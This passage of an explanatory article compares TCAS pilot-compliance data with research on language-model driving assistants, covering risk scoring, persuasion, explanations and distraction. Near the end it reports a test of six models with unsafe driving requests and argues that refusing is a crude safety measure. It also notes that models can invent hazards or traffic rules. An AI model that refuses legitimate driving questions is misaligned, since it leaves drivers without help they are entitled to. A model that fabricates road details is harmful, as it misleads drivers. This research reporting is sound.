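Many of the refusals were probably sensible. Aircraft landing side by side are deliberately close together, their pilots can often see each other, and following an instruction to climb means abandoning the landing. Londner and Moss also cite an analysis in which 51% of American resolution advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

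But in simulated dangerous encounters, their model predicted that pilots would be less likely to follow instructions when doing so would help most. Assuming average adherence in every encounter therefore underestimates the risk of collision. They suggest that advising a climb could sometimes be better than advising a theoretically safer descent, if pilots are more likely to follow the instruction to climb. Adherence-aware lane advice uses the same idea.

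The newest figures come from Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed 12 months of radar recordings from 2020 or earlier. They found 1,256 first advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

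Pilots' adherence to the instructions was measured in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed standard. Method B allows five seconds for the pilot to react and further time for the aircraft to change its vertical speed.

| Method and time after the instruction | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | Not separated | 34% | 5% |
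| A, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | Not separated | 17% | 11% |
| B, 8 seconds | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| B, 12 seconds | 54% | 28% | 6% | 1% | 11% |

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the pilot to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds later. Method A would probably count this as an opposite response, while Method B counts it as following the instruction.

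IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, quoted the 34% in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* as the share of pilots who manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may overcount these cases. Method B may be too generous, though. If a pilot has had 12 seconds to level off and is still climbing, but less steeply, Method B counts this as a weak response, even though the aircraft is still heading towards danger.

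By either method, pilots followed instructions to level off much more often than instructions to climb or descend. Method B's figures at eight seconds were 62% to 69% for levelling off, 30% for climbing and 34% for descending. But TCAS typically tells pilots to level off when they are approaching their assigned altitude and about to level off anyway. Some would therefore have levelled off without the instruction, so the figures for climbing and descending are a better guide to whether pilots will change their plans.

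Pilots who didn't respond early rarely responded later. Of 35 pilots who had not responded eight seconds after an instruction to climb, 22 were still being instructed to climb four seconds later, and none of those 22 had started to comply.

A weak response is better than none, but it can lose much of the benefit. A pilot who reacts on time but climbs at half the recommended rate gains only about 210 feet in 22.5 seconds, instead of 400.

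Pilots may not realise that their responses are weak. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said that crews had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. That is close to the 10% who gave no response or an opposite one under Method B, so pilots probably remember many of the weak responses as compliance.

Wording can also cause mistakes. Older versions of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead. The newer wording, "Level off, level off", describes the intended result.

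Few airline crews fly with TCAS instructions switched off, while drivers switch off their warnings far more readily. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights out of 122,068 (0.6%) with TCAS set to give traffic advisories but no instructions, not counting brief periods or low altitudes. They think most of these crews had selected the wrong setting by mistake.

### Letting the autopilot fly the instruction

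Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot to follow a resolution advisory, but Airbus offers a mode in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. European regulators approved it for the A380 in 2009, according to Airbus' *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009).

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that helps pilots respond to collision-avoidance alerts. A traffic advisory puts the function on standby, and a resolution advisory activates it. The autopilot, if engaged, then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the recommended range. The crew watches and can take over at any time, so this is a controlling system with an override. If the pilot is flying by hand, the function only advises, by showing guidance on the display.

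Airbus says the function helps crews respond promptly and correctly, avoid climbing or descending more than necessary, and reduce the risk that a sudden movement will injure passengers. A smaller manoeuvre is also less likely to set off alerts in other aircraft. These reasons match the Eurocontrol results, in which weak responses were much more common than refusals. The autopilot can correct a weak response and still leave the pilot free to refuse the instruction.

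In Airbus's analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. The sample may include only about 150 advisories, assuming the flights averaged eight hours and had advisories at the European rate. The 91% figure shows that crews accepted the function, but not how well it avoided other aircraft.

In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Automatic execution raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Such a manoeuvre looks dangerous, which may tempt pilots to intervene.

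Supervising this autopilot is easier than supervising a self-driving car for an hour, because the traffic advisory has just alerted the crew to the danger and most resolution advisories end within about half a minute.

Another Airbus function makes some TCAS instructions to level off unnecessary. If a traffic advisory sounds when an aircraft is close to its assigned altitude, the function automatically slows the climb or descent.

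### Why cars are different

Airline pilots are trained professionals with a duty to obey TCAS, and their employers can check whether they do, yet many respond weakly or not at all. Drivers have no duty to follow a recommended speed, and most have never practised responding to one, so a carmaker has little reason to expect perfect adherence from the public.

Training and supervision seem to help. Michalski and Drozdowski found that airline pilots generally followed instructions better than crews of cargo, business and military aircraft. But according to *TCAS RA Survey*, airline training covers some of the rarer and more demanding manoeuvres only about 30% of the time.

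Resolution advisories are also rare enough that a pilot is unlikely to tire of the sound, whereas a driver may hear several speed warnings on the way to work.

Pilots have more time than drivers, too. TCAS can give them five seconds to react because it acts during roughly the last minute before a possible collision. A reaction that slow would usually be too late for a driver approaching stopped traffic at motorway speed. Pilots can also usually climb or descend into empty air, while a driver who swerves may hit something else.

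When two aircraft both have TCAS, their units coordinate opposite manoeuvres before the pilots act. Most cars can't coordinate this way, so a system that tells one driver to change lane can only estimate what the driver in the next lane will do.

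## Spoken driving advice from language models

A TCAS instruction comes without a reason, as did the red line on the speedometer in the Illinois study. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could have explained the purpose of the gap to the driver who objected to 20 mph on a clear road. It can also answer questions or try to persuade a reluctant driver.

Giving reasons for the advice may matter a good deal, since Hasan and colleagues found that drivers cared about understanding it. One driver said the advice went against everything their father had taught them about driving. But software that can make advice convincing can also do so when the advice is bad.

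### From camera to voice

Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, describes how such an assistant could work:

1. Cameras film the road and the driver.
2. A recognition program labels the traffic, the car's movement, the driver's emotion and what the driver is doing.
3. A formula turns the labels into a risk score.
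4. A language model receives the labels, the score and a record of the driver's recent behaviour. It writes a message of at most 15 words, phrased as a suggestion.

A spoken version would also need a program to read the message aloud, and another to recognise the driver's replies.

Each label has a risk value between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by its confidence in the label. The total is

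risk = 0.20 × traffic + 0.20 × movement + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × behaviour

A risk score below 0.3 is low, and a score of 0.6 or more is high. A weary driver who makes a phone call while changing lanes in a traffic jam scores 0.72 if the program assigns every label with full confidence. If it mistakenly labels the driver calm, the score drops to 0.475, which is medium risk.

The formula also underrates the danger when a tired driver has dozed off on a clear road. It gives a score of only 0.59 (medium) because the good traffic conditions lower the total. Inoshita's message quality score also penalizes commands such as "pull over", which may be what this driver needs to hear.

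The recognition program averaged about 83% accuracy across the four labels. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right less than half the time. The language model then turns any wrong label into a fluent sentence, such as a suggestion to rest for a driver who isn't tired. It can also invent details not in the labels, such as a hazard or a traffic rule.

Every stage adds delay, and so does speaking the advice. At an ordinary pace, 15 words take about six seconds, which is acceptable for advice about routes or rest stops but far too long for advice to brake.

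Inoshita tested the messages on labels from recorded video clips and graded the messages with fixed rules and another language model. They scored 9.1% higher for relevance than stock messages. No driver heard them, so the grades don't measure whether anyone would have driven differently.

### Talking to ChatGPT at the wheel

For *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) put 40 people, average age 24, in a moving simulator. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes: one without an assistant, one with a scripted assistant and one with a voice assistant running on ChatGPT. Each drive included four unpleasant events, such as a child walking into the road or an aggressive driver honking from behind.

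After each event, both assistants gave the same sympathetic message, which a human operator triggered. With the ChatGPT assistant, drivers could also start a conversation whenever they liked.

| Variation in driving (lower is steadier) | No assistant | Scripted | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Position in lane | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

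With ChatGPT, people drove more steadily on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But steadier driving isn't always safer, since someone who brakes too gently for a child in the road also has low variation in acceleration. The researchers didn't report reaction times or collisions.

Of 39 participants who gave a usable answer, 25 liked the ChatGPT assistant best, 12 preferred no assistant and 2 preferred the scripted one. Participants rated ChatGPT as more competent than the script and felt more emotional trust in it. Ratings of how far they could rely on each assistant, which the researchers called cognitive trust, hardly differed (4.82 against 4.64).

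That caution was reasonable, because the assistant failed to handle about 35% of requests adequately. The causes included slow responses, misheard speech, a broken internet connection and poor links to the navigation system. The researchers last used the app in May 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

The study provides little evidence about driving advice because the assistant couldn't see the road. Drivers still sought such advice in 19 of the 251 remarks and requests that the researchers classified, for example by asking whether to overtake the car in front. The largest group was random questions, with 78, including one about linear programming.

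### Persuading drivers to put the phone down

*Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to change what people do while the car drives itself. The study simulated SAE level 3 and aimed to keep people from becoming so absorbed in a phone that they couldn't take over when the car signaled them to.

The researchers first interviewed 20 drivers, who wanted short, casual advice without orders or talk of terrible consequences. Their system gave GPT-4 a running text description of the traffic, pedestrians, road, light and weather, and of the driver's behavior as recorded by an eye tracker. GPT-4 decided whether to step in and wrote the message. It could use six strategies, which ranged from pointing out a risk to offering encouragement, and a cartoon face on the screen looked happy or anxious to match the message.

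The comparison condition used four fixed announcements, such as "Raining outside", which played whether or not the driver was paying attention. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed data from 36. They counted how often participants did things like read a phone or fetch an object from the back seat.

| Risk on the road | Other tasks, fixed announcements | Other tasks, persuasion |
|---|---|---|
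| None | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High | 1.66 | 3.11 |

With persuasion, people did about a fifth fewer tasks other than driving overall, but nearly twice as many when the risk was high. Xiang and colleagues describe this as a more balanced pattern. It looks like the wrong pattern for safety, since persuasion did worse only at high risk, when other tasks are most dangerous. Perhaps the friendly tone made the danger feel less urgent.

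The experiment also changed the wording, timing and screen together, so it can't isolate the effect of persuasion. It did not report how well people took over the driving. The Illinois drivers' dislike of indirect advice suggests that some people would object once they noticed the technique.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, October 2026) examines how software could judge a driver's state before it intervenes. The paper reviews earlier research and sets out a conceptual design, but contains no new data. In its main example, a car approaching roadworks asks the person inside to pause a film and look ahead, and the person glances up and says they are ready.

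The glance might mean that the driver understands the road layout, or only that they did as the car asked. The reply might reflect trust in the car more than an ability to take over. Asking the question also takes up some of the time left before the roadworks. Feng therefore wants experiments to measure drivers' understanding and their control of the car separately from what they say, and to give the assistant the option of staying silent.

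Feng also raises the possibility that people who get good restaurant or route advice from an assistant will come to trust its driving advice too. Nobody has established that this happens, but it seems plausible when the same voice gives all the advice.

### Coaches that explain

Driving lessons allow a more direct test of explanations. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) taught 41 licensed drivers to drive on a simulated racetrack. Participants drove, watched an AI coach drive four laps, then drove again. The main lesson was to follow the racing line, the fastest path through the bends.

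The researchers varied the explanation. A "what" instruction specified where to position the car, such as at the left edge of the track. A "why" explanation added the reason, for example that this widens the next turn and preserves speed. One group saw the racing line projected onto the track instead of hearing where to go.

| Explanation | People | Distance from racing line, change relative to no explanation | Workload after watching |
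|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | | 13.1 |
| Spoken what | 10 | 0.3 m closer | 14.0 |
| Spoken what and why | 11 | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| Projected what, spoken why | 10 | 0.3 m closer | 11.9 |

More explanation wasn't always better. People who heard both kinds complained of too much information, and their positioning didn't improve significantly more than that of the control group, which heard nothing. Those who heard only where to go improved their positioning, but their top speed rose by 9 mph less than the control group's. The projected line with spoken reasons improved positioning without this smaller gain in top speed. It also had the lowest workload score, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

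A spoken instruction such as "move to the left edge" leaves the driver to work out exactly where that is, while a line drawn on the road shows the position. Reasons are easier to give in speech than in a drawing.

Trust in the coach rose by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between groups, including the one that heard no explanations. Lap times fell by about 14 seconds on average across all the groups. Much of that improvement could be due to practice, since there was no comparison group that drove again without watching the coach.

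These people listened while the car drove itself, so they never had to steer while taking in an explanation. *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning* describes a 2024 simulator test of a learned coach on the same California track, with 7 coached drivers and 8 uncoached ones, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect.

### Whether reasons expose bad advice

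A reason for the advice gives the driver something to check. If the car recommends the right-hand lane "because the left is closed", a driver who can see that the left lane is open knows to ignore the advice. But a reason can also make people stop checking, which would worsen automation bias.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this. Thirty people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction an assistant suggested a turn and explained it, and about 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanation was a sentence, a picture with the relevant parts of the scene highlighted, or a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to the suggestion).

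People accepted significantly less wrong advice when it was explained in sentences than when it was explained with highlighted pictures, and they liked sentences best. However, the researchers had taught them beforehand how to spot a faulty explanation, for instance that any mention of the weather could mean the advice was wrong. A language model's mistakes don't come with such clear signs. After one mistake, people were also more likely to make another immediately with sentences than with decision trees.

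In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a self-driving car with explanations of its driving. The car drove identically and without fault each time, but the explanation was either accurate, wrong about the reason for an action, or wrong about both the action and the reason. Errors made viewers less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its driving ability.

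Neither experiment had a group that received no explanations, so they can't show whether explaining advice makes people better at rejecting it when it is wrong. The participants also weren't driving. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on other AI systems in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some cases and increased it in others.

How much a spoken reason helps a driver catch mistaken advice probably depends on whether the driver can check the reason in time. A false report of a distant queue sounds as sensible as a true one, so spoken reasons may help most with the mistakes that drivers were already fairly likely to catch.

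### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Experiments have tested the other concern, attention, more directly. For *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 drivers, aiming for 24 usable participants, and had them talk to Google's Gemini Live while driving on public roads in Maryland. A device on each driver's collarbone buzzed every few seconds, and the driver had to respond by pressing a button worn on one finger. People miss more buzzes when they are more mentally occupied.

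| Task while driving | Buzzes missed | Average glance at screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following on-screen directions only | 28.7% | 0.58 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s |
| One question to Gemini | 44.5% | 0.70 s |
| Longer conversation with Gemini | 43.0% | 0.63 s |
| Sums while memorising words | 52.3% | 0.48 s |

Average glance times were all far below the two-second limit in American guidelines. But people talking to Gemini missed about 50% more buzzes than people who were only following directions. They barely noticed this effect, since most of them strongly disagreed that the task took a lot of mental effort.

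Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support using such assistants in cars, because studies of everyday driving haven't linked hands-free calls to more crashes. Two of the five authors work for Google, which makes Gemini. The comparison with phone calls is reasonable, though drivers may make calls at quiet moments, while an assistant that gives advice would often speak when driving is difficult.

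Bond and colleagues cite a study in which drivers made fewer errors while talking to a passenger than on a hands-free phone, because the passenger could see the traffic and stop talking. Monk and colleagues cite a review that found both kinds of conversation impaired driving to a similar degree. An assistant that goes quiet at busy junctions is therefore worth trying, but it may still distract drivers.

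The participants in Maryland chatted about whatever they liked, so the study doesn't show whether advice about the road takes more or less attention than small talk. It might take less, because it directs the driver's mind to the traffic, or more, because the driver has to judge it and act on it.

### What is in cars now

Language models are already in production cars, mostly as general assistants. In *DriveSafe*, Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026) list Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault and Volkswagen among the companies that have introduced or announced such assistants, and say General Motors is working on one. They describe uses including conversation, personal suggestions, entertainment and vehicle diagnostics. None of these uses involves watching the road and telling the driver what speed to hold or when to change lane. The list dates from January 2026, and carmakers have probably added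 features since, but there is no good public evidence that spoken manoeuvre advice from a language model had reached ordinary buyers by the end of that year.

The distinction is blurry because a driver can ask a music assistant whether it is safe to overtake. Bond's participants asked such questions of software that couldn't see the road. A general assistant must then either decline or give driving advice it wasn't designed to give.

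Kumar and colleagues identified 129 risks of this kind, including illegal advice and confusion between countries' traffic laws. They wrote one unsafe request for each risk and tested the requests on six language models. The models refused between 0% and 86% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of risk. The models were small or older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models respond.

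Whether a model refuses to answer is also a crude measure of its safety. Whether a driver may overtake on the right depends on the country and the road, and a model that correctly explains the local rule is more useful than one that refuses.
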